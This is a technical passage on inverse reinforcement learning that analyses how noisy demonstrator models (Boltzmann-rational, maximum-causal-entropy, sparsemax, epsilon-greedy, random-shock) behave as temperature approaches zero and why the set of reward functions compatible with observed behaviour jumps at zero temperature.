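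Without discounting, p would be 2/3, and each of the three routes would have probability 1/3. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses this case to argue against the Boltzmann-rational model, which gives the routes probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, on the grounds that routes with the same reward should not become less likely because they branch later. The paper's model predicted the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers slightly better, matching 78.8% of the distance driven on unseen trips, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model. Because the difference is small and the drivers were noisy, this is weak evidence about how a nearly optimal demonstrator would break ties.

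The two limits can be much further apart than 0.50 and 0.65. Suppose two actions tie at every step after Y, while only one action is available at each step after X. The later choices multiply the odds of Y by 2^γ, 2^(γ²) and so on, for a combined factor of 2^(γ/(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9 the odds are 512 to 1, so the demonstrator takes Y 99.8% of the time although X is just as good.

Jhaveri and colleagues report a three-state simulation in which the learned policy's probability of taking one of two optimal actions seems to fall to zero. In the exact limit, that probability must remain above zero, because the odds between tied actions stay within the range given above.

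They also propose obtaining the uniform limit with an agent that computes its soft values at one temperature, σ, and chooses actions at another, τ, with σ/τ falling to zero. In the example with three routes, the odds of Y are then 2^(γσ/τ) to 1. Setting σ = τ gives the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, and σ = 0 gives the Boltzmann-rational one.

### What the limit depends on

To find the uniform limit, it is enough to know which actions are optimal. The maximum-causal-entropy limit depends on the dynamics as well, but on nothing else about the reward. As τ falls to zero, every term with a positive gap drops out of the equation for W, leaving

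W(s) = log Σ exp(γ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′)),

where the outer sum now runs only over the optimal actions in s. Neither the reward nor any gap appears in this equation. Two rewards with the same optimal actions thus have the same limiting policy under either model, even if one makes a mistake a thousand times as costly as the other does.

Jhaveri and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the scale of the rewards can also influence the maximum-causal-entropy limit. Their theorem rules this out for finite processes, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes neither which policies are optimal nor their entropies.

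If we add a second, worse option after X, the effect of its gap on the demonstrator's choices vanishes as temperature falls. The next table shows the probability that a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator takes Y when γ = 0.9 and the new option has a gap of either 0.5 or 1.

| Temperature τ | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.585 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.651 |
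| Limit | 0.651 | 0.651 |

At τ = 1 the worse option still adds a fair amount of entropy, which makes X more attractive by an amount that depends on the gap. At τ = 0.1 the two columns are nearly equal. The value 0.585 appears twice because a gap of 0.5 at temperature 0.5 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at temperature 1.

### Near-ties

All these limits assume a fixed reward, so that τ eventually becomes much smaller than every nonzero gap. At any given temperature, some gaps may still be as small as τ or smaller. If an action has a gap of cτ, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator prefers the best action to it with odds of exp(c) to 1, no matter how small τ is. At τ = 0.01, for example:

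| Gap | Gap divided by τ | Odds of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.000045 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Only gaps comparable with the temperature τ produce odds clearly different from both 0 and 1. Lowering τ from 0.01 to 0.001 shifts this range to gaps a tenth as large.

A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator's choices also depend on near-ties it would face later. If one of the two options after Y is worth cτ less than the other, the odds of Y against X are (1 + exp(−c))^γ to 1. These odds fall from 1.87 for an exact tie to 1.33 for c = 1, and approach 1 as c grows. The nearly tied option counts as a fraction of a full option, and that fraction depends only on c.

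Near-ties also explain how both bounds on the loss can hold. With two actions, the expected loss is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)). At a given temperature τ, this reaches its maximum of about 0.28τ when the gap Δ is about 1.28τ. The exponential rate therefore holds for each fixed reward as τ falls, but a bound that covers all rewards cannot be better than proportional to τ.

With a continuum of actions, even a single fixed reward can produce the slower rate. Suppose the actions are the numbers x from 0 to 1, and action x earns x less reward than the best action. The expected loss is then close to τ at low temperatures, because there are always actions within τ of the best. Weed notes that the exponential rate relies on a positive smallest gap, which a finite problem always has.

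Weed calls the smallest gap "quite brittle", since a single nearly optimal alternative can make it tiny. Suppose the two suboptimal actions have gaps of 0.01 and 1, and τ = 0.1. The demonstrator's expected loss is only about 0.005, because it often picks the action that loses 0.01 but rarely the one that loses 1. Yet the factor exp(−0.01/0.1), which uses only the smallest gap, is about 0.9 and suggests that the demonstrator is still far from optimal. Weed handles such cases by grouping all alternatives within a chosen tolerance of the best. The loss is then at most the tolerance plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the gap between this group and the rest grows. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bound in this example is about 0.0104.

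A policy can have a small loss and still be far from both limits. If the gap between two actions always equals the temperature τ, the reward approaches an exact tie as τ falls, but the demonstrator keeps choosing the better action 73% of the time. With an exact tie, that share would be 50%, and with a fixed gap it would approach 100%. The limiting policy therefore depends on how the reward and the temperature change together, which is also why the set of compatible rewards can jump at zero temperature.

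## Why the set of compatible rewards jumps at zero temperature

The compatible set of a reward r at a known temperature τ consists of all rewards that give the demonstrator the same policy as r. At τ = 0, this policy is the limit of the demonstrator's policy as τ falls to zero. The compatible set is the same at every positive temperature but larger at τ = 0.

1. At every positive temperature, the compatible set of r is its shaping class.
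2. Potential shaping depends on the discount factor and the transition probabilities but not on τ. The compatible set is therefore the same at every positive temperature, and its limit as τ falls is that same shaping class.
3. At zero temperature, the compatible set is the optimal-action class of r. The limiting policy takes exactly the optimal actions, and nothing else about the reward affects it.
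4. If any action is suboptimal in any state, the optimal-action class is larger than the shaping class, because the gap of that action can take any positive value.

As the temperature falls to zero, the set of compatible rewards therefore does not converge to the set at zero temperature. In the choice among A, B and C, the gaps for B and C must be 1 and 1.5 at every positive temperature, but at zero temperature they can be any two positive numbers.

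The policy changes continuously as the temperature falls to zero. If two rewards have the same optimal actions but different gaps, their policies differ at every positive temperature, but the difference shrinks to zero in the limit. Policies that are equal at every positive temperature must have the same limit, but policies that differ at every positive temperature can also have the same limit.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the second derivative of the soft value with respect to the reward to measure how strongly the policy reacts when the reward changes in a given direction. If this derivative is zero in some direction, no amount of data can reveal the reward in that direction. The paper proves that the directions with a zero derivative do not depend on the reward. Since behavior depends only on r/τ,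 these directions are also the same at every positive temperature.

In a one-off choice, the second derivative for B's reward is π(B)(1 − π(B))/τ, which is about 0.18 at τ = 1 and 0.00045 at τ = 0.1. B's gap remains identifiable at every positive temperature because this derivative is positive, but the derivative approaches zero as τ approaches zero.

### When nothing jumps

If every action is optimal in every state, the rewards with those optimal actions form a single shaping class, so the compatible set is the same at zero temperature as at every positive temperature.

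An observer who does not know the temperature loses less information at zero temperature than one who does, because behavior at positive temperatures lets them infer only the ratios between gaps. At positive temperatures, the compatible set therefore also contains every positive multiple of r and every reward that differs from such a multiple by shaping. If only one action in one state is suboptimal, there is no ratio to infer. The observer knows only that this single gap is positive, as at zero temperature, so the compatible set does not jump. If two or more actions are suboptimal, in the same state or in different ones, the ratios between their gaps are identifiable at every positive temperature but not at zero.

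### Fixing the reward or fixing the policy

The jump occurs when the reward stays fixed and the demonstrator's temperature falls to zero. An observer could instead hold the policy fixed and lower the temperature in the model that explains it. The result then depends on whether the policy gives every action positive probability or only some of them.

The set of compatible rewards does not jump at zero temperature if the observed policy takes every action with positive probability. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator at temperature τ, the compatible rewards are τ log π(a|s) plus any potential shaping. The formula for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator differs only by a term that also shrinks with τ. As τ falls to zero, τ log π(a|s) goes to zero, and only the shaping terms remain. The same set is compatible at τ = 0, because the demonstrator would take every action only if all of them were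 optimal.

For example, probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 for A, B and C fit a reward for A that is higher than B's by 1 and C's by 1.5 at τ = 1, or by 0.1 and 0.15 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0, they fit only an exact tie, assuming that an optimal demonstrator may divide its choices among tied actions in any proportion. If it always broke ties evenly, no reward would fit these probabilities at τ = 0.

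Villin and colleagues describe the same effect as an error in the observer's assumed temperature. If the observer assumes a temperature ten times too low, the inferred reward is ten times too small. The shrinking reward therefore doesn't show what happens when the demonstrator actually becomes more deterministic.

The opposite happens if the fixed policy is deterministic. At any positive temperature, a demonstrator with finite rewards takes every action with nonzero probability, so no finite reward fits the policy "always A". At τ = 0, every reward in the feasible set fits, so the set of compatible rewards jumps from empty to an entire cone. The same happens if the policy never takes some action in just one state, although the set at τ = 0 is smaller when the policy takes several actions in some states.

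Villin and colleagues exclude deterministic demonstrators from their framework for this reason. They suggest approximating such demonstrators with a low temperature, which makes the constants in their guarantees larger.

| Held fixed | Rewards that fit at τ > 0 | Limit of these sets | Rewards that fit at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward r | Shaping class of r | Shaping class of r | Optimal-action class of r |
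| A policy that takes every action | Shaping class of τ log π | Shaping class of the zero reward | Shaping class of the zero reward |
| A deterministic policy | None | None | Feasible set |

### Why the convergence cannot be uniform

At each positive temperature τ, a noisy model maps each reward to a policy. As τ falls to zero, the policy for each reward converges to a limit. This convergence cannot be uniform across rewards, so no single temperature, however low, brings the policies for all rewards close to their limits.

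The proof uses total variation, a standard distance between two sets of probabilities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, and so the largest amount by which the two can disagree about any group of actions. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses it to study why small changes in reward can abruptly change the behavior of trained language models. Xu proves that, for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, changing every reward by at most δ changes the policy in each state by at most

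δ / (2τ(1 − γ)).

The same bound holds for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, because the change also moves every optimal Q-value by at most δ/(1 − γ), so both functions are continuous at every positive temperature. In a one-off choice between two tied options, the bound gives the exact rate of change, 1/(2τ), which is 0.5 at τ = 1 and 50 at τ = 0.01.

The limiting function takes only finitely many values, because the optimal actions determine the limiting policy. With |A| actions, each state has 2^|A| − 1 possible sets of optimal actions, so there are at most (2^|A| − 1)^|S| limiting policies. The choice among A, B and C has seven limiting policies.

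The convergence is not uniform, because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous and the limiting function is not. The limiting function takes only finitely many values, and the space of rewards is connected, so it could be continuous only if it were constant. It is not constant, since some rewards make A the best action and others make B the best.

At every positive temperature τ, some rewards make the gaps of B and C positive but tiny compared with τ. The noisy demonstrator then chooses almost evenly among the three actions, while the limiting policy always takes A, so the total variation distance between the two policies can be arbitrarily close to 2/3. Xu finds a jump of the same form for a demonstrator who breaks ties evenly. When m actions are tied, the slightest improvement to one of them moves the policy by (m − 1)/m in total variation.

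Information is lost even when the policy converges uniformly, so non-uniform convergence alone does not explain the loss. Suppose an observer knows that the gaps of B and C are both at least 0.5. This excludes near-ties, and for all remaining rewards the policy is within 2 exp(−0.5/τ) of its limit, so it converges uniformly. The limit is "always A" for every such reward, so at zero temperature the observer learns nothing more about the gaps. Similarly, for any positive τ, the function f(x) = τx takes a different value at each x between 0 and 1, but it converges uniformly to the constant 0 as τ goes to 0.

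### What changes if the observer allows a tolerance

No observer knows a policy exactly, so the jump might occur only because we require two policies to be exactly equal. Suppose the observer treats two policies as the same if the total variation distance between them is at most ε in every state.

Compare gaps of 1 and 1.5 for B and C with gaps of 2 and 0.9. The rewards disagree about which of the two is the better second choice. On Skalse and Abate's scale, which ignores shaping and the overall size of a reward and runs from 0 to 1, they are about 0.44 apart. This distance does not depend on the temperature, but the distance between the policies does:

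| Temperature τ | Total variation between the policies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.00012 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000015 |

An observer with a tolerance of 0.01 can clearly distinguish the two rewards at τ = 0.5, barely at τ = 0.2 and not at all at τ = 0.1. With a tolerance of one in a million, the observer can distinguish them at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.05.

For each gap, the next table gives the full range of values that an observer with a tolerance of 0.01 cannot rule out when the true gaps are 1 and 1.5.

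| Temperature τ | Gap of B | Gap of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 1.42 to 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.39 to 1.64 |
| 0.2 | at least 0.82 | at least 0.91 |
| 0.1 | at least 0.46 | at least 0.46 |
| 0.05 | at least 0.23 | at least 0.23 |
| 0 | any positive number | any positive number |

Once the demonstrator takes an action with probability ε or less, the observer can no longer rule out that the demonstrator never takes it, so the gap for that action has no upper limit. This happens at a temperature of about 0.33 for C and about 0.22 for B. As the temperature falls further, the lower limits on the gaps approach zero.

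With a fixed tolerance, the set of compatible rewards grows as the temperature approaches zero, instead of jumping at zero. The observer still loses information about the reward, but this happens before the demonstrator stops making mistakes.

### The order of the limits

The size of the compatible set near zero temperature depends on whether the tolerance or the temperature goes to zero first.

If ε goes to zero at a fixed positive temperature, the observer eventually excludes every reward outside the shaping class. Lowering the temperature afterwards changes nothing, so the final set of compatible rewards is the shaping class.

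If τ goes to zero at a fixed tolerance, any two rewards with the same optimal actions eventually become indistinguishable, because their policies approach the same limit. Two rewards with different optimal actions have different limiting policies. As there are only finitely many of these, some smallest distance separates them, and any tolerance below that distance keeps them apart. In the three-action choice the smallest distance is 1/3, between an even choice among all three actions and an even choice between two of them. The rewards that become and remain compatible as τ falls are therefore exactly the optimal-action class, and lowering ε afterwards changes nothing. In symbols, if C(τ, ε) is the compatible set,

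lim τ→0 (lim ε→0 C(τ, ε)) = shaping class,

lim ε→0 (lim τ→0 C(τ, ε)) = optimal-action class.

At any fixed positive temperature, a reward in the optimal-action class may lie outside the compatible set because its gaps are too close to zero. The lack of uniform convergence matters for such rewards because they enter the set only at lower temperatures.

The tolerance can also shrink along with the temperature, for example because the observer collects more data from a more careful demonstrator. Suppose ε = exp(−k/τ) for some positive constant k. To learn the gap of an action, the observer needs a tolerance smaller than the probability of that action, which is about exp(−Δ/τ). Whether k exceeds the gap therefore decides the result. With true gaps of 1 and 1.5, the compatible gaps approach these limits:

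| Tolerance | Gap of B | Gap of C |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | zero or more | zero or more |
| exp(−0.5/τ) | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| exp(−1.2/τ) | exactly 1 | at least 1.2 |
| exp(−2/τ) | exactly 1 | exactly 1.5 |

With k = 1.2, the observer learns the gap of B but not that of C. Neither order of limits produces this result. The zeros appear in the first row because a limit of sets includes its boundary. A reward for which B ties exactly with A never becomes compatible, but rewards arbitrarily close to it do.

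Even at a fixed temperature, tolerating small differences between policies can cause a separate problem, because very different rewards may then count as compatible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that under any continuous behavioral model, two rewards can produce almost identical policies and still be as far apart as possible on the paper's measure of reward distance. At τ = 1, for example, rewards of 0.01, 0 and 0 for A, B and C make A the best action, and rewards of −0.01, 0 and 0 make it the worst. The probability of choosing A differs by only 0.0044, because both demonstrators choose almost at random. Skalse and Abate show that excluding small rewards doesn't help, because the same large shaping term can be added to both.

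This result covers all possible rewards at once, including those that leave the demonstrator arbitrarily close to indifference, so it does not conflict with the order of limits, which concerns one fixed reward. At a fixed positive temperature, a small enough tolerance still recovers that reward up to shaping. The extreme disagreement also depends on a scale that treats two tiny but opposite preferences as complete opposites. The low-temperature examples need no such rescaling, because their gaps differ by 1 and 0.6 at every temperature.

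### Why the reward-policy pairs converge anyway

For a choice between only two actions, A and B, a graph can show all possible rewards and policies. Let x be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and plot the probability of A against x:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−x/τ)).

At a positive temperature τ, the probability of choosing the first of two actions is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as x, the first action's value minus the second's, increases. As τ falls, the curve steepens and approaches a step that stays at 0 for negative x, rises vertically at x = 0, and stays at 1 for positive x. The step includes the vertical segment because every probability is optimal when the two actions tie.

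As τ falls to zero, the curves converge to this step as sets of points, in the Painlevé–Kuratowski sense. This means that every point on the step is a limit of points on the curves, and that no such limit lies off the step.

The rewards that fit a given policy are the values of x where the horizontal line at that policy's height meets the curve. At height 0.9, the line meets the curve once, at x = τ log 9, and this point moves to zero as the curve steepens. At height 1, the line never meets the curve while τ is positive. If the reward stays fixed at x = 1, the line rises as τ falls, from height 0.73 at τ = 1 to 0.99995 at τ = 0.1, and meets the curve only at x = 1. At τ = 0, the line reaches height 1 and the curve becomes a step, which the line meets at every x from 0 upward.

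The set of all reward-policy pairs can therefore converge even though the set of rewards compatible with one policy does not. As the temperature approaches zero, the upper part of the curve becomes almost flat, but a horizontal line at almost the same height still crosses it at a single point. The line overlaps the upper part of the curve only at zero temperature, when that part is exactly flat and at the same height.

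The same convergence holds in any finite decision process. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, it follows from Hédy Attouch's 1977 theorem about convex functions, such as the maximum of several numbers, and their subgradients, which are the slopes of the planes that touch the function from below. A convex function has one subgradient where it is smooth and many at a kink. *A slope generalization of Attouch theorem* (Daniilidis, Salas and Tapia-García, 2023) states the result for finite dimensions, which is that if convex functions converge in a suitable sense, their sets of point-subgradient pairs also converge.

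In a one-off choice, the function is the soft value

τ log Σ exp(r(b)/τ),

and its slopes with respect to the rewards are the choice probabilities. As τ falls, it converges to the largest reward, from which it never differs by more than τ log |A|. The largest reward has a kink wherever actions tie, and the slopes there are all the ways of dividing the choices among the tied actions. Attouch's theorem therefore gives exactly the convergence seen in the picture. In a sequential problem, the function is the soft value averaged over the starting states, and its slopes are the occupancy measure, which determines the policy if the process can start in any state.

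A direct argument also covers the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Suppose that, as τ falls to zero, some rewards approach r and their noisy policies approach π. If an action has a positive gap Δ under r, its gap under the nearby rewards eventually exceeds Δ/2, so its probability goes to zero under either noisy model. Thus π never takes an action with a positive gap, which makes π optimal for r.

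Conversely, take any policy π that is optimal for r, however it divides its choices among tied actions. For each τ, define a new policy p that takes action a in state s with probability proportional to

(π(a|s) + τ) exp(−Δ(s,a)/τ).

This policy takes every action and approaches π, because π(a|s) is positive only where Δ is zero. At the same time, τ log p(a|s) approaches −Δ(s,a). The reward

τ log p(a|s) + V⋆(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′)

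therefore approaches r. It produces p exactly for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator. Subtracting τ times the logarithm of the largest probability in each state makes it produce p for a Boltzmann-rational one, and this correction vanishes as τ falls.

The construction works even for the pair that seems least plausible, the all-zero reward and the policy "always A". At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.046 between A and each of the other actions, B and C, makes the demonstrator choose A 98% of the time. At τ = 0.001, a gap of 0.007 is enough for 99.8%. As τ falls to zero, the gaps shrink to zero and the policy approaches "always A". Every feasible reward is thus a limit of rewards that fit nearly deterministic behavior at low temperatures.

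The convergence of pairs also explains why the jump can only add rewards. A reward that fits the demonstrator's policy at every positive temperature must also fit the limiting policy, but a reward that fits at no positive temperature may fit it as well. Xu describes the same asymmetry for optimal actions. If an action stays optimal as the reward approaches a limit, it is also optimal at the limit, but other actions may tie with it there.

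## How the result depends on the kind of noise

At any positive temperature, an observer can infer the size of every gap from the two noisy demonstrators' choices, because they make every mistake occasionally and make mistakes with larger gaps less often. Demonstrators with other kinds of noise may lack either property. Some never make a mistake whose gap exceeds a certain size, and others make mistakes with small and large gaps equally often. In both cases, the observer may be unable to infer the size of a gap even though the demonstrator still visibly makes mistakes.

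### A general formula for the compatible rewards

A list of nonnegative numbers d(s,a) is the occupancy measure of some policy, meaning the discounted frequencies of its actions, if and only if, in every state s,

Σ d(s,a) = ν(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′),

where ν(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first sum runs over actions and the second over all pairs of a state s′ and an action a′. The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts the ways of getting there.

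These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners like a triangle or a cube. We assume the process can start in any state, so each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. For the choice among A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". A policy that takes all three actions lies inside the triangle, and one that takes only two lies on an edge.

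Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study demonstrators that maximize

Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) − τF(d).

Here F, the regularizer, is a convex function that usually penalizes concentrated choices. If F is minus the causal entropy, this is the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, and if τ is zero, the demonstrator is optimal. The paper proves that a reward explains the occupancy measure d exactly when

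r = τ∇F(d) + n, with n in N(d).

The gradient ∇F(d) lists the slopes of F with respect to each frequency. If F has a kink at d, any of its subgradients can take the gradient's place. N(d) is the normal cone of the polytope at d, which contains every vector n such that

Σ n(s,a) d(s,a) ≥ Σ n(s,a) d′(s,a)

for all other occupancy measures d′. If we think of n as a reward, this inequality means that no policy earns more than the demonstrator's. The normal cone is therefore the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator, and noise shifts that set by τ∇F(d).

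In a one-off choice with probabilities p(a), the formula follows from the fact that the demonstrator cannot do better by moving a little probability from one action to another. The net benefit of extra probability,

r(a) − τ ∂F/∂p(a),

must therefore be the same for every action the demonstrator takes. For an action it never takes, the net benefit can be any amount up to that common level, because the demonstrator cannot lower a probability below zero.

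Inside the polytope, every frequency is positive and the normal cone contains only the shaping directions. Each frequency that reaches zero adds a direction to the cone, because the observer can lower the reward of the missing action without limit. At a corner, each state has only one action left, and the cone has as many dimensions as the reward space.

For the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the slope of F is log π(a|s), which becomes infinitely steep as the probability approaches zero. Suppose a demonstrator who always takes the best action moves a small probability p to an action with a gap of Δ. This lowers the expected reward by pΔ but adds more than τp log(1/p) to the entropy bonus, so it raises the total whenever p is below exp(−Δ/τ). The demonstrator therefore never stays at a corner or an edge. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the reward is identifiable up to shaping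 under any regularizer that becomes infinitely steep at the boundary.

In a sequential problem, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator maximizes average Q⋆ plus τ times the entropy of its choice in each state, rather than a single objective of this form for the whole problem. The same argument therefore applies state by state.

### Noise that stops at a positive temperature

A quadratic penalty,

F(p) = ½ Σ p(a)²,

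also rewards a demonstrator for spreading out its choices, but its slope is only p(a), which stays finite. In a one-off choice, the resulting policy is

p(a) = max(0, r(a)/τ − c),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this policy sparsemax, because it can leave out poor actions entirely, and the corresponding bonus sparse Tsallis entropy.

With the quadratic penalty and two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, the demonstrator chooses the worse action with probability (1 − Δ/τ)/2 if Δ is below τ, and never if Δ is τ or more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with rewards of 0 and 2 at τ = 1. With entropy regularization, the demonstrator chooses the better action 88% of the time. With the quadratic penalty, it always chooses the better action, so the observer learns only that the reward gap is at least 1.

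In the three-action choice, with gaps of 1 for B and 1.5 for C, the demonstrator drops the two mistakes at different temperatures:

| Temperature τ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Compatible gaps of B | Compatible gaps of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | at least 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | at least 1 | at least 1 |
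| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |

As τ falls, the demonstrator stops choosing C at τ = 2 and B at τ = 1. Each time, the compatible gaps for the dropped action jump from a single number to an unbounded range. Below τ = 1 the policy no longer changes, and both gaps can be anything from τ upward. This region grows smoothly into the quadrant for an optimal demonstrator, so there is no further jump at zero. The Boltzmann demonstrator's jump at zero temperature therefore depends on noise that gives every action some probability, however small.

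The example also contradicts an appendix to *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022), which extends the paper's identifiability results from entropy to any strongly convex, differentiable regularizer. The quadratic penalty is strongly convex and differentiable, yet it loses the gaps. The derivation inverts the relation between values and probabilities with an equation that holds only for actions the demonstrator takes. For an action the demonstrator never takes, the equation becomes an inequality, which many rewards satisfy. The extension is correct if the observed policy takes every action with positive probability.

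### Constraints and ε-greedy choices

Even an entropy bonus doesn't reveal every reward gap if the demonstrator has to obey a constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour are mainly interested in safety constraints, which cut off part of the polytope and create new edges and corners. In their example, the rewards are again 0 and 2 and τ is 1, but the demonstrator may take the better action at most 75% of the time. Without the limit it would do so 88% of the time, so it takes that action exactly 75% of the time. It would do the same for any gap of at least log 3, or about 1.10, so the observer sees both actions regularly but can't find an upper bound for the gap.

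The ε-greedy demonstrator, a standard model in reinforcement learning, is an extreme case. It takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the n available actions at random, possibly the best one again. With ε = 0.3 and three actions, it takes A, the best, 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, whether B and C are worse than A by 1 and 1.5 or by 0.01 and 1,000. As Rolland and colleagues point out, the observer learns which action is best but nothing about the size of these gaps. This holds for every ε below 1, while at ε = 1 the choices are completely random and the observer can't identify the best action either.

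In a one-off choice, an ε-greedy demonstrator acts as if it maximized reward alone but had to take each of the n actions with probability at least ε/n. It gives the best action all the probability left after the others receive this minimum. With three actions, the possible policies form a triangle. The minimum probabilities restrict the demonstrator to a smaller triangle inside it, and its policy is a corner of that smaller triangle. Although the demonstrator takes every action, its policy is still compatible with every reward function that has the same optimal action. Lowering ε to zero therefore causes no sudden loss of identifiability, because the sizes of the reward gaps were never identifiable.

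### Errors in judging values

Another way to model noise is to suppose that the demonstrator misjudges how good the actions are. Its errors act like the independent random shocks in the economic model, where a Gumbel distribution gives the Boltzmann probabilities in a one-off choice, but they can follow other distributions too. With two actions, the demonstrator makes a mistake when the difference between the shocks exceeds the gap Δ, so the distribution of the shocks determines the probability of a mistake:

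| Shock on each action | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −b and b | (2b − Δ)²/(8b²) if Δ < 2b, otherwise 0 |
| Gumbel with scale τ | 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)) |
| Gaussian with standard deviation σ | Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)) |
| Cauchy with scale c | arctan(2c/Δ)/π |

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the Gaussian, but extreme values are so common that it has no finite variance.

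For two actions, this description is equivalent to the one with regularizers. If p is the probability of a mistake, a demonstrator with a regularizer R(p), which includes the temperature, maximizes −Δp − R(p), so R′(p) = −Δ. A demonstrator with random shocks has the same p if the difference between the shocks exceeds −R′(p) with probability p. As p goes to zero, −R′(p) grows without limit if the shocks are unbounded and stays finite if they are bounded. The quadratic penalty, for example, corresponds to a difference that is uniform between −τ and τ.

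With bounded shocks, an observer can recover the gap only if it is below a cutoff. If the shocks are uniform, the demonstrator never chooses an action whose reward is 2b or more below the best. With Gumbel, Gaussian or Cauchy shocks, the probability of a mistake keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero. An observer who knows the distribution and its scale can therefore recover the gap from the exact probability, unless the scale is zero.

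The three unbounded distributions still differ greatly in how fast mistakes disappear. The following table gives the probability of a mistake when the gap is 1 and b, τ, σ or c equals the scale in the first column.

| Scale | Uniform | Gumbel | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.079 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.00020 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.000045 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.063 |

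To compare how much an observer can learn about the gap from each choice, statisticians use Fisher information. It is the square of the slope of p with respect to Δ, divided by p(1 − p). The best achievable standard error after N choices is about 1 divided by the square root of N times the information. When the noise is small compared with the gap, the formulas above give:

| Shock | Approximate information per choice |
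|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 |
| Gumbel | exp(−Δ/τ)/τ² |
| Gaussian | exp(−Δ²/(4σ²)) × Δ/(4√π σ³) |
| Cauchy | 2c/(πΔ³) |

With Cauchy shocks, halving the noise halves the information, so the observer needs twice as many choices for the same precision. With Gumbel shocks and a gap of Δ = 1, going from τ = 0.1 to τ = 0.05 requires about 5,500 times as many. With Gaussian shocks, the number needed grows even faster as the noise shrinks, because the information decays exponentially in the square of Δ/σ.

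A demonstrator can therefore become more deterministic without an exponential loss of information. But a demonstrator with Cauchy shocks is careful in a strange way. It makes a mistake that loses a large amount of reward Δ with probability about 2c/(πΔ), so the expected loss is about 2c/π however large Δ is. It would make a mistake that loses 1,000 units of reward only a thousand times less often than one that loses 1 unit.

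The assumed noise distribution matters most when mistakes are rare. If a demonstrator choosing between two actions makes a mistake 27% of the time, an observer who assumes Gumbel shocks with τ = 1 infers a reward gap of 1. Assuming Gaussian shocks with the same standard deviation gives 1.12, and assuming Cauchy shocks with a scale of 1 gives 1.8. If the demonstrator makes a mistake only 4.5 times in 100,000, Gumbel shocks with τ = 0.1 again imply a gap of 1, Gaussian shocks with the same standard deviation imply 0.71, and Cauchy shocks with a scale of 0.1 imply about 1,400. Even an observer who knows the probability of a mistake exactly can be wrong about the gap by a factor of a thousand, and the probability for a single pair of actions is not enough to determine which distribution is right.

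### Comparisons between outcomes

Instead of watching a demonstrator, an observer can ask a person which of two outcomes is better. Developers who train language models on human preferences often assume Boltzmann noise in the answers. If G₁ and G₂ are the total discounted rewards of the two outcomes, the person prefers the first with odds of

exp((G₁ − G₂)/τ) to 1.

The logarithm of the odds, multiplied by τ, is the difference in total reward. Skalse and colleagues find that when the outcomes are pieces of behavior of any length, such comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, without even the usual freedom of potential shaping. This is because the person can compare a single transition with an empty piece of behavior, which has a total reward of zero, so the odds give the reward of that transition directly.

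If the person compares only complete histories that begin in a starting state, some shaping does not affect the comparisons. Here the reward may depend on the next state s′, and shaping adds v(s) − γv(s′) to it. In the discounted sum along a history, these terms cancel except for v in the starting state, so the comparisons stay the same if v has the same value in every starting state. The comparisons also don't determine the reward for transitions the process can never reach.

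A person who makes no errors reveals only how they rank the outcomes. If the only available outcomes are A, B and C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0.5 lead to the same choices as rewards of 1,000, 1 and 0.5. Longer sequences of behavior can reveal more. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, receiving B twice in a row is worth 1.9 times as much as receiving it once, so a person who prefers A to two Bs reveals that A is worth more than 1.9 times as much as B.

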